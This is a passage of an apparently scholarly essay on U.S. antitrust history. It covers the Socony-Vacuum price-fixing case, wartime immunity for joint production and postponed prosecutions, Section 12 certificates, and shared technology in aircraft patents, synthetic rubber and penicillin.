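Officials knew about the programme almost from the beginning. On March 12, 1935, Arnott described it to the Petroleum Administrative Board, which advised Ickes. When the board's chairman asked whether it broke the antitrust laws, Arnott said he thought it did not. He did not ask for approval. The next day he told an industry meeting that earlier attempts at formal agreements had vanished in Washington "in a sort of cloud of mystery".

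On April 2 Ickes warned Arnott in a letter that agreements between companies needed specific approval to be protected by the recovery act. He asked Arnott to report any existing agreements and offered to consider them. Later that month the board told Arnott to hold no more stabilisation meetings without one of its representatives present, and to hear every part of the industry before making decisions. Arnott's group considered the conditions impossible. Yet the companies offered to prove that in May the board's chairman had asked Arnott to do for Pennsylvania's refiners what he had done in the Midwest.

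The *Schechter* decision came two weeks after that request. The committee met to consider what to do without a code and decided to carry on. It kept meeting every month until February 1936.

### Why official knowledge gave no immunity

A federal grand jury in Wisconsin indicted the companies in December 1936. The trial jury convicted 16 companies and 30 individuals, though the judge later ordered new trials for some and acquitted others. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, 12 companies and five men remained. The fines were $5,000 for each company and $1,000 for each man.

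The companies admitted that they had never obtained the approval the recovery act required, but argued that the government's knowledge and encouragement showed that the programme was reasonable. In May 1940 the Court rejected this argument by five votes to two. Justice Douglas wrote that even if officials had "winked at" the programme or tacitly approved it, the companies had no immunity, because Congress had specified exactly how to obtain it. Otherwise, he reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would be setting national policy in place of Congress and the officials it had chosen.

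Douglas added that even a proper approval would have expired with the recovery act in June 1935. The companies kept buying for months afterwards, and the law treats a continuing conspiracy as renewed each day.

The companies had some grounds to feel misled, since one department had encouraged the kind of conduct that another prosecuted. Arnott's lawyer had advised him in July 1934 that Ickes's first letter was "not precisely an approval" but would protect him for all practical purposes. Still, their complaint of official double-dealing is weak, because Ickes had told them in writing what was missing and invited them to apply, and they had not.

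### How the case fixed the rule on prices

The appeals court had wanted a jury to decide whether the programme was reasonable. Douglas held that this question did not arise, because any agreement made for the purpose and with the effect of "raising, depressing, fixing, pegging, or stabilizing" a price is illegal per se. The programme was illegal even though the companies had paid the market price and some competition continued. By taking surplus gasoline off the market, they had put a floor under the price.

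He gave two main reasons. First, cartels have always blamed ruinous competition, so if courts accepted that excuse, they would have to judge whether prices were reasonable in every case. Second, a price that is reasonable today may be unreasonable next year, and no court can keep checking it. He went further in a footnote, writing that competitors could be guilty even if they lacked the power to affect the market, because the crime lay in the agreement.

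Justice Roberts argued in dissent that the companies had only removed a harmful practice and remained free to compete on price. He relied on *Appalachian Coals, Inc. v. United States* (1933), in which the Court had allowed coal producers to set up a joint selling agency to deal with their own distress surplus. Douglas said the coal plan had not aimed to fix market prices and had not yet started. The distinction is thin, and his claim that the Court had followed one rule for over 40 years "without deviation" is hard to reconcile with the earlier case. Later courts nevertheless followed Douglas. They have narrowed the per se rule in marginal cases, but they still apply it to ordinary price fixing among competitors.

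### Drafting a permission that holds

Congress has to decide what the permission is for. A statute might let an official approve written agreements among quarries to share trucks after a flood, for up to six months, if one company alone could not repair the roads in time. That would give the official a purpose, limits and a test. A statute covering any agreement that "strengthens the industry" would be much closer to the one in *Schechter*. The Court has accepted phrases as loose as "the public interest" in laws, such as those on railways, where the rest of the statute made their meaning clearer.

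The risk also depends on whom the agreement binds. Hughes distinguished the codes from a law that only gives immunity to volunteers, so Congress probably has more freedom to protect a voluntary agreement than to impose one on firms that refuse to join. If outsiders must obey, an official needs real authority to reject or change what the companies propose. A law that let the largest frontier developers set release limits for smaller ones would face the objection that defeated the 1935 coal act. It would be easier to defend if the developers could only propose limits to an agency and the law gave the agency a standard to apply.

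The companies then need approval from the official the statute names, in the form it prescribes. After *Socony-Vacuum*, it is dangerous to rely on an encouraging letter or a friendly meeting with officials, particularly if their department does not bring antitrust cases. The approval should describe the actual agreement, because the permission in *Socony-Vacuum* to settle local price wars did not cover a regional buying programme. It also needs an end date that the companies can plan around. The recovery act promised 60 more days of protection after it expired, but only for approved conduct.

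## Production agreements and suspended prosecutions in the Second World War

In May 1940, the Supreme Court decided *Socony-Vacuum*, Germany invaded France, and Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. Manufacturers could hardly convert to war work on that scale without talking to one another, but *Socony-Vacuum* had held that an official's encouragement was no defence. Over the next two years, the Justice Department promised not to prosecute certain joint action, the armed services gained the power to postpone antitrust cases, and Congress passed a statute granting immunity.

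### Jackson's letter on industry committees

Attorney General Robert Jackson made the promise on April 29, 1941, in identical letters to the two civilian agencies then managing defence production and prices. *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*, a 1942 article by Hamilton, contains much of the text. Hamilton headed the National Defense Section of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and helped to run the procedure he described.

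Either agency could ask an industry to form an advisory committee, which had to represent the whole industry. The committee could gather information and make recommendations, but it could not decide policy or press a company to comply. If the agency wanted companies to act, it had to ask each of them itself.

Suppose the Office of Production Management wanted can makers to use less tin. A committee of can makers could report how much tin each kind of can needed and recommend a 15 percent cut. The office would clear the general plan with the Justice Department, then send each can maker a written request approved by the office's general counsel. Each can maker would answer to the office, not to the committee. Jackson promised not to prosecute companies that complied in good faith.

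This was a promise not to prosecute, so customers could still sue. Jackson kept the right to seek an injunction if companies continued a practice he thought harmful after being told to stop. But he had closed a gap that the War Industries Board left open in 1917, when it sent the steelmakers away to agree on prices among themselves. By 1942 the War Production Board, which had replaced the production office, called the committee meetings, supplied the chairman and kept full minutes.

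TIME reported in May 1941 that the steel industry and then the oil industry had begun to form committees. Harold Ickes, whose encouragement had failed to protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*, was now the government's petroleum coordinator. That June he exchanged letters with Jackson so that his recommendations to the industry would fall under the new procedure.

Many of the arrangements the Justice Department cleared reduced civilian use of scarce materials, including tin, cork, chrome, nickel and silk. Others were meant to raise output, including a plan to make ammonia more efficiently and an agreement among aircraft companies to license patents to one another. The department also cleared a cut in car production before the government stopped all production of civilian cars in February 1942.

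Small manufacturers used the procedure to form pools that bid together. Suppose the Army wants 20,000 gun mounts and five machine shops can each make 4,000. None can take the contract alone, so a joint bid gives the Army one more supplier. If each shop could make all 20,000, the same joint bid would remove four competitors. In October 1941 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, agreed that shops could discuss such pools if the production office had asked them to in writing. They could act only on a plan that the office had approved and submitted to the Justice Department. Manufacturers formed local pools in places such as Ypsilanti, Toledo and Queens, and the makers of household washing and ironing machines formed a national one.

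Jackson's procedure became less important as the government gained wider powers to ration materials, because a company following a compulsory order had no agreement to defend. Hamilton thought informal arrangements were still useful where officials lacked those powers or needed more flexibility than a regulation allowed.

### Arnold and the postponed cases

Thurman Arnold, who had run the Antitrust Division since 1938, believed that preparing for war required more antitrust enforcement. Less than two weeks after the war began in Europe, he told an oil industry association that policing combinations had become more important than ever (Arnold, 1939, *The Antitrust Laws as the First Line of Defense Against War Profiteering*).

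Arnold's investigators soon found evidence for this view. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI* describes the case against Bausch & Lomb, an American maker of military optical instruments. The company had agreed with Carl Zeiss of Germany not to sell outside the United States without Zeiss's consent, and it settled the case in 1940. The division also challenged restrictions on aluminium, magnesium, tungsten carbide and other materials that weapons factories needed. In these cases Arnold could argue that breaking up an agreement would increase war production.

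The companies and the armed services complained that the cases took executives and engineers away from their work. On March 20, 1942, Biddle, Arnold and the secretaries of war and the navy sent Roosevelt a joint proposal, which he accepted the same day. Biddle and the relevant secretary would examine each investigation, prosecution or suit to decide whether it would seriously interfere with the war effort. If they disagreed, the secretary could have it postponed by stating in a letter that it would seriously interfere. Biddle could appeal to Roosevelt, whose decision was final.

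The plan had several safeguards. The officials would make each decision public, postponement would not clear the company, and cases of fraud against the government would go ahead. The officials also promised to ask Congress to keep the time limits for prosecution from running out, and Congress did so. Roosevelt added that the service secretaries must be satisfied in each case that prosecution would harm the war effort.

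Under the arrangement, an antitrust case could proceed unless a service secretary objected. Bernard Hollander, a longtime lawyer in the division, later called this a moratorium on all or most antitrust matters, though the terms were narrower than that. The government's civil suit against Alcoa, the dominant aluminium producer, continued through the war and produced a landmark ruling in 1945. But the armed services rarely had to defend their objections. In the First World War the attorney general had asked for the delays himself, whereas in the Second the departments that bought the weapons could overrule him unless the president intervened.

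In a 1943 article quoted by O'Keefe, the journalist I. F. Stone, who supported Arnold, counted 21 postponed cases, including five against du Pont and two against General Electric. All but one were criminal, and the government had already obtained indictments in all but two. Hollander put the total at about 25. This was not a first-hand count, since he joined the division only after the war, but it is compatible with Stone's earlier one.

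The service departments then began to stop investigations before a grand jury could indict anyone. One investigation concerned Hawaiian pineapples, which were less obviously connected with weapons production than tungsten was. Another led to three proposed indictments over freight rates in the Midwest. Joseph Eastman, the director of defence transportation, opposed them, and the War and Navy departments agreed with him. They would allow charges only against labour leaders and others accused of using a strike to make a trucking company raise its rates. Biddle and Arnold refused to proceed on those terms.

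In his last major fight, Arnold wanted to bring criminal price-fixing charges against the railroads. The defendants would have included Averell Harriman, who chaired the Union Pacific. The government dropped the case on national defence grounds, and Arnold left in 1943 to become a federal appeals judge. O'Keefe finds it unclear why he pursued the railroads despite the moratorium, but the terms of the March arrangement may explain it. They let him prepare any case he liked and left it to others to stop him.

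After the war the Antitrust Division brought many cases over cartels and price fixing, according to Hollander. The postponed cases had mixed outcomes. A grand jury had indicted General Electric over tungsten carbide in August 1940, but the company did not go on trial until 1947. The court convicted it in 1948 and imposed modest fines. The Justice Department brought a civil suit against the railroads in 1944, but in 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto and exempted their joint rate-setting from antitrust law, provided that a federal commission approved the agreements.

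### Certificates under Section 12

Postponing a government case did not prevent private suits. Congress addressed these in the last section of the Small Business Mobilization Act, which Roosevelt signed on June 11, 1942. Congress wrote most of the act to bring small factories into war production. The act created the Smaller War Plants Corporation, with $150 million in capital, to lend these factories money and to take on government contracts that it could divide among them.

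Section 12 gave the power to grant immunity to the chairman of the War Production Board, Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive. Nelson had to consult the attorney general and then certify in writing that an action, or a decision not to act, was "requisite to the prosecution of the war". Nobody could then prosecute or sue companies over that conduct under the antitrust laws or the Federal Trade Commission Act, as long as the companies were complying with his written request or approval.

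Section 12 specified exactly whose signature companies needed, and it protected them from lawsuits by customers as well as from prosecution. Its main weakness was that the attorney general had no veto. *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency* (Abrams, 1952) points out that Nelson had to consult him but did not need his consent. The 1950 statute that adopted the same idea for the Korean War required the attorney general's approval.

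Congress relied on publicity to prevent abuse. The attorney general had to print every certificate in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and report to Congress at least every 120 days. But he had to publish the details of the underlying plan only if he thought doing so was in the public interest, so readers might learn that Nelson had approved an arrangement without learning its terms.

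By August 21, 1942, ten weeks after the act, the Federal Register (1942) had published certificate number 10, which covered a directive of the petroleum coordinator. At least ten certificates were therefore issued during the war. Abrams, who headed the Justice Department section that reviewed such agreements in the Korean War, described how Section 12 worked but did not give a total. Without one, it is hard to judge how often companies needed full immunity. Jackson's procedure was in wide use before Section 12 existed, so the certificates cannot account for most of the early cooperation.

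Nelson could withdraw a certificate at any time, but anything the companies had already done under it stayed protected. Section 12 was to expire six months after the war ended unless Congress or the president ended it sooner. According to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense, Appendix*, Truman transferred the power to the secretary of commerce in May 1947. Justia's *Small Business Mobilization Act* (2012) records that Congress repealed the section on July 25, 1947, and let outstanding certificates run for six more months unless officials revoked them. Some companies could therefore have kept their immunity until January 1948, more than two years after the fighting stopped.

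### How a certificate would protect shared deliveries

Truck lines were good candidates for this kind of agreement because tyres were scarce after Japan cut off most of the country's natural rubber. The Federal Register (1942) for November 19 lists an arrangement for Yellow Truck Lines and the Northern Transportation Company to coordinate their services. It may have been authorised under the transport authorities' own powers rather than by a Section 12 certificate, but a simplified version of it shows what a certificate would have done.

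Suppose two trucking companies each send a half-full truck between the same two cities, 150 miles apart, six nights a week. Together the trucks drive 1,800 miles a week. If the companies combine their loads and take turns, the trucks drive 900 miles and wear out half as many tyres. In peacetime, competitors who split the nights this way would risk prosecution for dividing the market. Their customers would lose the choice between two services and might sue for triple damages.

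With a certificate the lines would proceed as follows.

1. The transport authorities draw up a plan stating which line runs on which nights and how the two share the revenue.
2. Nelson consults the attorney general, approves the plan in writing and certifies that it is requisite to the war.
3. The attorney general publishes the certificate, and neither prosecutors nor customers can bring an antitrust case over the shared runs.

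Suppose the two lines also agree to raise their rate from 50 to 60 cents per hundred pounds. If the approved plan does not mention rates, the certificate does not cover the increase, and a customer can sue over it. But if the plan sends all Army freight to the two lines, a third truck line cannot challenge the arrangement under antitrust law, however much business it loses. It would have to persuade Nelson to withdraw the certificate.

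Supervision could easily weaken when an official depended on the industry he supervised. Eastman was responsible for getting carriers to cooperate, so he needed their help every day and had a reason to overlook their other agreements. He also helped to stop the prosecution of Midwestern freight groups for fixing rates.

### What the agreements added to output

American industrial production more than doubled between 1939 and 1943. Factories built about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, up from roughly 6,000 in 1940. Most of this growth had causes other than the agreements. Millions of workers were still unemployed in 1940, and the government was about to start buying in almost unlimited quantities. It also paid for around two-thirds of the roughly $26 billion spent on new factories and equipment during the war, which removed much of companies' risk of being left with idle plants afterwards.

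Compulsory orders also drove much of the shift to war production. The War Production Board banned or limited civilian products and, from 1943, allotted steel, copper and aluminium to each war programme. A carmaker that could no longer build cars did not need an agreement with its rivals to switch to tanks. Agreements were more useful for what officials could not easily order, such as sharing production methods. The work on synthetic rubber and penicillin depended heavily on such sharing.

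Oil is perhaps the industry with the strongest case for cooperation. Crude production rose 27 percent, from 3.84 million barrels a day in 1941 to 4.89 million in July 1945. The 1946 official history of the Petroleum Administration for War, which Ickes headed, credits teamwork among officials, industry committees and producers, and says that no government agency had to compel the companies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2025) reprints parts of the history for a case about oil companies' wartime operations in Louisiana.

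Other details in the same history make this hard to accept in full. In January 1942 the agency began recommending a monthly production rate for each oil state. By the middle of the year it had decided that recommendations were too weak, and in July it replaced them with certifications. A June 1945 letter in the court file explained that a state commission had no choice but to meet the volume the agency certified. The agency could also refuse an operator the steel pipe needed to line a well.

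California comes closer to a test of voluntary cooperation, because the state did not regulate crude production. Before the war, its producers had a voluntary system that recommended how much each field, pool and well should pump. The agency adopted the system in December 1941 and had an industry committee prepare proposals every month. Sharing out production this way would look very much like a cartel in peacetime, but the wartime government wanted as much oil as the fields could sustain, so it had no reason to tolerate quotas that kept oil off the market.

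When German submarines cut the tanker route from the Gulf of Mexico to the East Coast, Midwestern producers pumped their wells faster than engineers thought wise. This supplied the eastern refineries but reduced the amount of oil that the fields could eventually yield. A cartel might have conserved more oil by limiting output, but it would have done so when the country needed the oil.

The agreements probably helped most where companies had knowledge or idle machines to share. But the government was also placing the orders, providing much of the capital and threatening compulsion, so it would be a mistake to credit the agreements with the doubling of output.

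### Which companies won the contracts

War contracts went mostly to large companies. Hamilton reports that by July 1941, 56 corporations held almost three-quarters of defence supply contracts by value. The best-known figures for the whole war come from the Smaller War Plants Corporation's 1946 report, *Economic Concentration and World War II*. Between June 1940 and September 1944, the government awarded about $175 billion in prime contracts, meaning contracts made directly with it. The 100 largest contractors received about two-thirds of this, and the top 33 just over half.

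Prime contractors subcontracted some of the work, but much of that went to other large companies. Manufacturers with fewer than 500 employees had about 52 percent of manufacturing jobs in 1939 and 38 percent in 1944. Companies with more than 10,000 employees raised their share from about 13 percent to 30 percent. These figures come from the corporation, whose job was to argue for small business and which had an interest in showing how badly small firms had fared. The 1944 figures also include shipyards and aircraft factories at their wartime peak, and many of those jobs disappeared when the orders stopped.

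The antitrust permissions came too late to explain this concentration, because the 56 corporations already had their contracts before Congress passed Section 12 and before the service secretaries could postpone a case. Military buyers preferred companies with large engineering staffs, and it was easier to deal with a few of them than with thousands of small shops. Congress recognised part of the problem in the 1942 act, accepting that the government might have to pay small plants a higher price per unit. The Smaller War Plants Corporation's *Sixteenth Progress Report* (1945) still warned against concentrating more industry in areas that already had a great deal of it.

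The permissions may still have protected the largest companies from losing market share. General Electric and du Pont, both large war contractors, were among the companies that benefited most from the postponed cases. If the courts had ended the two companies' restrictive agreements in 1942, smaller firms might have entered those markets while demand was high.

### Executives on loan to the government

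As in the First World War, many of the officials running war production were executives who kept their company salaries and served for a dollar a year or nothing. The Senate's special committee on the defence programme, led by Harry Truman, criticised the practice. In June 1941 it faulted the Office of Production Management for relying on Alcoa's assurances that there would be enough aluminium, when the country was already running short. In January 1942 it objected more generally to executives whose companies stood to gain from government decisions. It thought that most were honest, but that they tended to see problems as their industries did and had been slow to convert civilian factories and to use small ones.

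The same danger had appeared in Britain. Hamilton quotes a June 1940 article in *The Economist* on how the government had recruited its wartime controllers from organised industry. The magazine argued that these men had sought as much production as they could get without disturbing their industries' customs or future profits, though it did not accuse them of lacking patriotism. It added that the government had to bring in outsiders to make tanks and aircraft nine months too late. The article was a polemic written in a desperate month, but it described a conflict of interest that could affect even well-meaning executives.

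Nelson replied to the committee in January 1942 that he needed people who understood how complicated industries worked, and that only industry had enough of them. Many had family and financial commitments based on their company salaries and could not live on government pay. He had a point, because a career official could not easily tell whether a factory that made refrigerators could make machine guns, or how long the change would take.

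The argument is stronger for consulting executives than for putting them in charge. Jackson's procedure was meant to keep these roles separate by having company representatives advise and officials decide. That separation meant less when the official making the request was also on a company's payroll. Truman's committee disliked Nelson's answer but deferred to him because it believed one person should run the production programme and choose its staff.

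## Pooled technology: aircraft patents, synthetic rubber and penicillin

During the two world wars, the government brought together rivals in the aircraft, synthetic rubber and penicillin industries, mainly to share technical knowledge. Such sharing spreads what some companies already know, so that others can make a good product sooner, but it can also weaken the incentive to create new knowledge, as the patent pools of the 1930s seem to have done.

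Suppose a better wing joint would save each of ten aircraft manufacturers $60,000 and would cost $100,000 to develop. If one manufacturer already has the design, giving it to the other nine saves them $540,000. But if nobody has developed it yet, a manufacturer that had to share it for free would spend $100,000 to save $60,000, so it would not develop the joint. If it could charge each rival $20,000, it would collect $180,000 on top of its own $60,000 saving, so it would go ahead.

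### The aircraft patent pool

In 1906 Orville and Wilbur Wright patented their method of keeping an aircraft level by twisting the wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer, used hinged flaps instead. The Wrights argued that their patent covered flaps too, sued him in 1909 and eventually won. Curtiss then made a small change to his controls, which forced the Wright company to sue again.

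According to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988), the Wright company's successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 for every aircraft anyone built. Some manufacturers hesitated to take government contracts for fear of being sued. In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement, and a federal advisory committee on aeronautics later proposed that manufacturers license their patents to one another.

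Wright-Martin wanted a royalty of 5 percent and the committee offered 1.25 percent, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. The government applied pressure and offered rewards. Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take over the patents, and officials promised large orders to companies that cooperated. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and soon received contracts worth millions of dollars.

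In July the companies formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run the pool. Each member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aircraft it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of the $200, Curtiss $40 and the association $25. Payments to Wright-Martin and Curtiss would stop once each had received $2 million or its patent had expired. A manufacturer of 1,000 aircraft would pay $200,000, compared with $1 million at Wright-Martin's original price. After newspapers attacked the "aircraft trust", the members halved the royalties.

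Members also had to license their future aircraft patents to one another, usually for nothing. Three arbitrators could award a royalty if an invention had been expensive to develop or was "a radical departure from previous practice". The agreement did not cover engines or instruments. If a company left the pool, its existing patents stayed in it.

The arbitrators awarded payment for only 51 of the 159 patents that members submitted to them between 1929 and 1935, and refused it for 87. Members had paid $4.36 million in royalties by 1933. All but $360,000 went to the industry's founders, the Wright and Curtiss companies, for their original patents, leaving little for later inventors.

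### Had patents blocked aircraft production?

The pool could speed up production only if patent disputes had been slowing it down. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that they had not, and that the government, as the dominant buyer, invented the problem to get the patents cheaply. A summary of their case on Oxford University Press's blog (2014) notes that the Wrights never used their court victory to stop Curtiss from manufacturing. He built the country's leading aircraft business while the dispute continued. The pool also cut the royalty on the Wright patent to about 1 percent, in a year when Congress treated 5 percent as fair for a patent owned by an enemy.

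Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, also argues that litigation did not discourage production and attributes the industry's slow start to other causes. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), accepts that America had fallen far behind Europe by 1917 but finds little solid evidence that the patent suits were responsible. But Patent Progress's *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015) disputes one of Katznelson and Howells's main claims. Patent Progress is an advocacy blog that favours patent reform, so it has an interest in defending the older view that patent litigation held the industry back.

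Curtiss's success shows that the Wright patent had not kept competitors out of the industry, but a smaller manufacturer might still have turned down an order if it could not tell what it would owe patent holders. Bittlingmayer notes that government contracts usually made the manufacturer pay any patent award. The pool removed that uncertainty. It is harder to credit the pool with increasing production, because American manufacturers still fell far behind their wartime promises after joining. European governments had also been buying aircraft in large numbers for years, which probably explains more of Europe's lead than American patent law does.

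### The suit that ended the aircraft pool

The pool had no fixed end date. It continued after the war despite repeated investigations, and a presidential commission in 1935 called it the opposite of a monopoly. In March 1972, 55 years after two cabinet secretaries had asked for the pool, the Justice Department sued the association and 20 manufacturers under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

In *United States v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association* (1972), the Department of Justice alleged that the association's members had agreed to stop competing in research. Each member had to license its future patents to the others, so none could gain a lasting lead from an invention. Members also could not buy exclusive rights to an outsider's patent, so an independent inventor could not get Boeing and Lockheed to bid against each other for them. In 1973 Donald Baker, an antitrust official, described the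 pool as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others".

Bittlingmayer thought the pool was poorly designed for suppressing invention. Between 1968 and 1972 it included only 121 of 1,548 new aerospace patents, about 8 percent. Members also competed hard for customers. Douglas built 93 percent of the aircraft in American airline fleets in 1944 but only 27 percent in 1965, while Boeing's share rose from less than 1 percent to 36 percent. Over roughly the same period, cruising speeds rose from under 200 miles an hour to more than 500.

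These figures show that the manufacturers had not formed an ordinary cartel, but not how much more they would have invented without the pool. Much of the gain in speed came from jet engines, which the pool excluded, and the military paid for a great deal of the research. The low number of pooled patents could mean that the pool hardly mattered, or that members saw little point in patenting what they would have to give away.

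The government's evidence was no better, since its complaint did not estimate how much invention the pool had prevented. The companies agreed to end the pool in a 1975 settlement, so no court decided the question. Lampe and Moser later found that patenting fell in fields where competitors had pooled their patents, which makes the government's theory more plausible but does not prove it for aircraft.

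### Standard Oil and I.G. Farben

Companies began sharing knowledge about synthetic rubber privately long before the government got involved. In 1927 and 1929, Standard Oil of New Jersey made agreements with I.G. Farben, the German chemical cartel. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, describes the terms. Standard handed over shares worth $65 million and gained control of a process for making fuel, except in Germany. Standard would stay out of chemicals, and I.G. would stay out of oil except in Germany. A joint company would develop new ways of making chemicals from oil, with five-eighths of the returns going to whichever partner had contributed the process.

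O'Keefe classes these agreements as an illegal division of markets. They helped the two partners share knowledge while controlling who else could use it. I.G. developed Buna S, a synthetic rubber suitable for tyres. In 1937 Standard's chemists discovered another, butyl, which later proved useful for inner tubes. According to IPBiz (2005), I.G. had the right to refuse licences for the Buna patents, so an American tyre company that knew about the rubber could still be barred from making it.

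Standard seems to have been the more generous partner. The New Republic's *Standard Oil Axis Ally* quotes Thurman Arnold's testimony that in 1938 Standard sent I.G. information about butyl while the German government was refusing to release Buna. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later accused I.G. of deliberately withholding what it knew, but the judges found no instance of I.G. failing to pass on information, according to the ruling reproduced by the Mazal Library. This suggests that the lack of permission to manufacture was a greater obstacle than secrecy.

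When war began in Europe, I.G. assigned the American rights to Standard. On December 19, 1941, less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor, the American owners pooled their synthetic rubber patents in the Rubber Reserve Company, a federal agency. Time gave much of the credit to pressure from the Justice Department. On March 25, 1942, Standard settled the department's antitrust case by accepting a consent decree, a negotiated court order. Standard had to make the disputed patents available without royalties during the war, and it and its fellow defendants paid fines totalling $50,000.

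The next day, Arnold told Senator Truman's committee that the agreement with I.G. had caused the rubber shortage. The agreement had certainly discouraged other companies from entering the business, but it was not the only cause. Natural rubber was cheaper, so few companies would have built large synthetic plants without a subsidy, and the government was slow to provide one. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* blames the design of the government's programme, delays in construction and Jesse Jones, the official who controlled the money.

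### How the rubber companies shared

The government paid for the synthetic rubber plants and owned them, while private companies designed and ran them. Standard and the four largest tyre companies began exchanging information on Buna S in December 1941. In 1943 Standard granted Rubber Reserve a free licence for the life of its Buna S patents. Rubber Reserve could pass this licence on to any company that cooperated and licensed its own patents in return. Operators could therefore use a common recipe without first negotiating over who owned each step.

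American companies made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds in 1941. Production of Buna S alone was under 4,000 tons in 1942, then rose to about 182,000 in 1943, 670,000 in 1944 and over 700,000 in 1945. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) reports that the government controlled around 51 plants and that output of all synthetic rubbers exceeded 830,000 tonnes in 1945.

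Public money and guaranteed demand explain much of this growth. So does the use of alcohol, which the oil companies had resisted, to make butadiene, a gas that Buna S required in large amounts. Manufacturers could also make it from petroleum, which promised to be cheaper in peacetime, but the petroleum processes were largely untested, whereas European plants had used alcohol for years. In April 1942 the programme planned to make butadiene for 700,000 tons of rubber almost entirely from petroleum.

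Senators from farm states with surplus grain to sell forced officials to plan to make far more butadiene from alcohol. The senators turned out to be right, as alcohol supplied over four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943 and the plants using it later ran at up to 213 percent of their rated capacity.

In July 1942 Arnold charged that officials with links to an oil-company patent pool were rejecting outsiders' methods. Solo found no conspiracy. He thought the large companies dominated the programme because they had created it and because Rubber Reserve lacked the technical staff to question them. Outsiders could be at a disadvantage even without a conspiracy, because an official who could not evaluate a new process had to ask the outsider's competitors about it.

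Even existing knowledge spread poorly in some parts of the programme. The butadiene agreement sent all requests for information through one technical adviser, who also ran a research institute part-time. To get information from a rival, a company had to know what the rival had, ask for it and justify the request.

The butadiene agreement also paid each producer a royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound, which the producer had to share with the owners of any patents it used. This could discourage a producer from adopting a rival's better process. An operator making 100 million pounds a year with its own process would keep the full $125,000 royalty. If it switched to a rival's process that cut costs by $1 million, the government would get the saving, because it reimbursed the costs, and the rival could claim the $125,000.

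### Where the better rubbers came from

Between 1942 and mid-1952 the government spent about $41 million on synthetic rubber research, including $24 million at private companies and $13 million at universities. Solo argued that this money produced almost no important inventions. A company with a research contract had to share its synthetic rubber results, received the same operating fee whether it discovered anything, and could not use a discovery to take customers from its rivals.

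Solo's best evidence is cold rubber, which is made at low temperatures and wears better than ordinary Buna S. B.F. Goodrich held nine patents on a complete process before the war and put them into the pool. After the war, its researchers told him that they had not pushed the idea because the company could not profit from it. Phillips Petroleum, which had no research contract, took German findings that American investigators had brought home and turned them into a working process. The government joined the effort in 1949. By various estimates, cold rubber treads lasted 10 to 30 percent longer than natural rubber ones.

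A second improvement came from a Goodrich chemist, Emmet Pfau, who thought that adding oil would make a tougher grade of synthetic rubber soft enough to use. His superiors were not interested, and he moved to General Tire, which ran a government plant but had no research contract. To avoid revealing the process, General Tire developed it with a Canadian company instead of at the American plant. The method produced better tread rubber and cut the cost of raw materials by perhaps 20 percent.

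Rubber Reserve responded by paying another tyre company to develop a rival version. It also gave research contracts to Phillips and General Tire, but Solo found no further significant inventions from either company. In 1955, six months after the government sold its plants, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced a synthetic material very close to natural rubber, which the official programme had sought for more than a decade. Solo concluded that the companies had done this work privately, in the hope of patents and profits.

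Morris (2017), in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, a history first published in 1989, also judged the programme a failure and concluded that vigorous competition best stimulates innovation. That verdict fits the programme's industrial inventions better than its basic science. At Cornell, the physicist Peter Debye used programme funds to develop a way of measuring giant molecules from the light they scatter, and laboratories around the world adopted his method.

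Solo's evidence also mixes the effects of sharing with those of guaranteed fees. A company that recovers all its costs has little reason to improve, even if it owns every patent. And cold rubber was slow to arrive partly because refrigeration equipment was scarce during the war. Still, Goodrich ignored two inventions that companies outside the research programme thought worth pursuing. Sharing did help one of those companies, Phillips, which started from German research that was open to everyone.

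### Penicillin

Penicillin needed a different kind of cooperation, because its discoverers had not patented the drug and nobody knew how to make it in large quantities. In July 1941 two Oxford scientists, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, brought the mould to the United States. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould grew far better in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. The laboratory shared its methods and mould strains with drug companies.

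The government's Committee on Medical Research urged the companies to work together. Merck and Squibb agreed in early 1942 to exchange their findings, and Pfizer joined them that September. In 1943 the War Production Board took charge of expanding penicillin output. It chose about 20 companies from more than 170 candidates and gave them priority for scarce equipment. After clearing the exchange with the Justice Department, it also circulated technical reports among them. The companies paid for most of the plants themselves, helped by generous tax treatment.

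| Year | American output, billion units |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 |
| 1944 | 1,663 |
| 1945 | over 6,800 |

The price of 100,000 units of penicillin fell from about $20 in 1943 to less than 10 cents in 1949. Better mould strains and huge fermentation tanks made this possible, but buyers benefited because many companies had learned to make the drug and no patent on penicillin itself kept others out. If Merck, Squibb and Pfizer had kept the knowledge to themselves, prices could have stayed much higher despite the same technical progress.

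The companies exchanged mould strains and laboratory results more willingly than the details of large-scale fermentation and purification, some of which they held back and which could give them an advantage after the war. Pfizer, which had long experience of fermentation, opened a deep-tank plant in Brooklyn in March 1944 and soon made about half of the country's penicillin. By its own account, Pfizer shared its methods with competitors, but they could not get its engineers' experience from a written report.

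The government and the companies also tried to make penicillin chemically, without the mould. Hundreds of American and British chemists exchanged confidential reports. The work helped establish the drug's structure but did not lead to a practical synthesis. John Sheehan, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, achieved the first one in 1957, after most of the other chemists had given up. The problem was extremely difficult, so the failure is weak evidence that sharing reduced anyone's effort.

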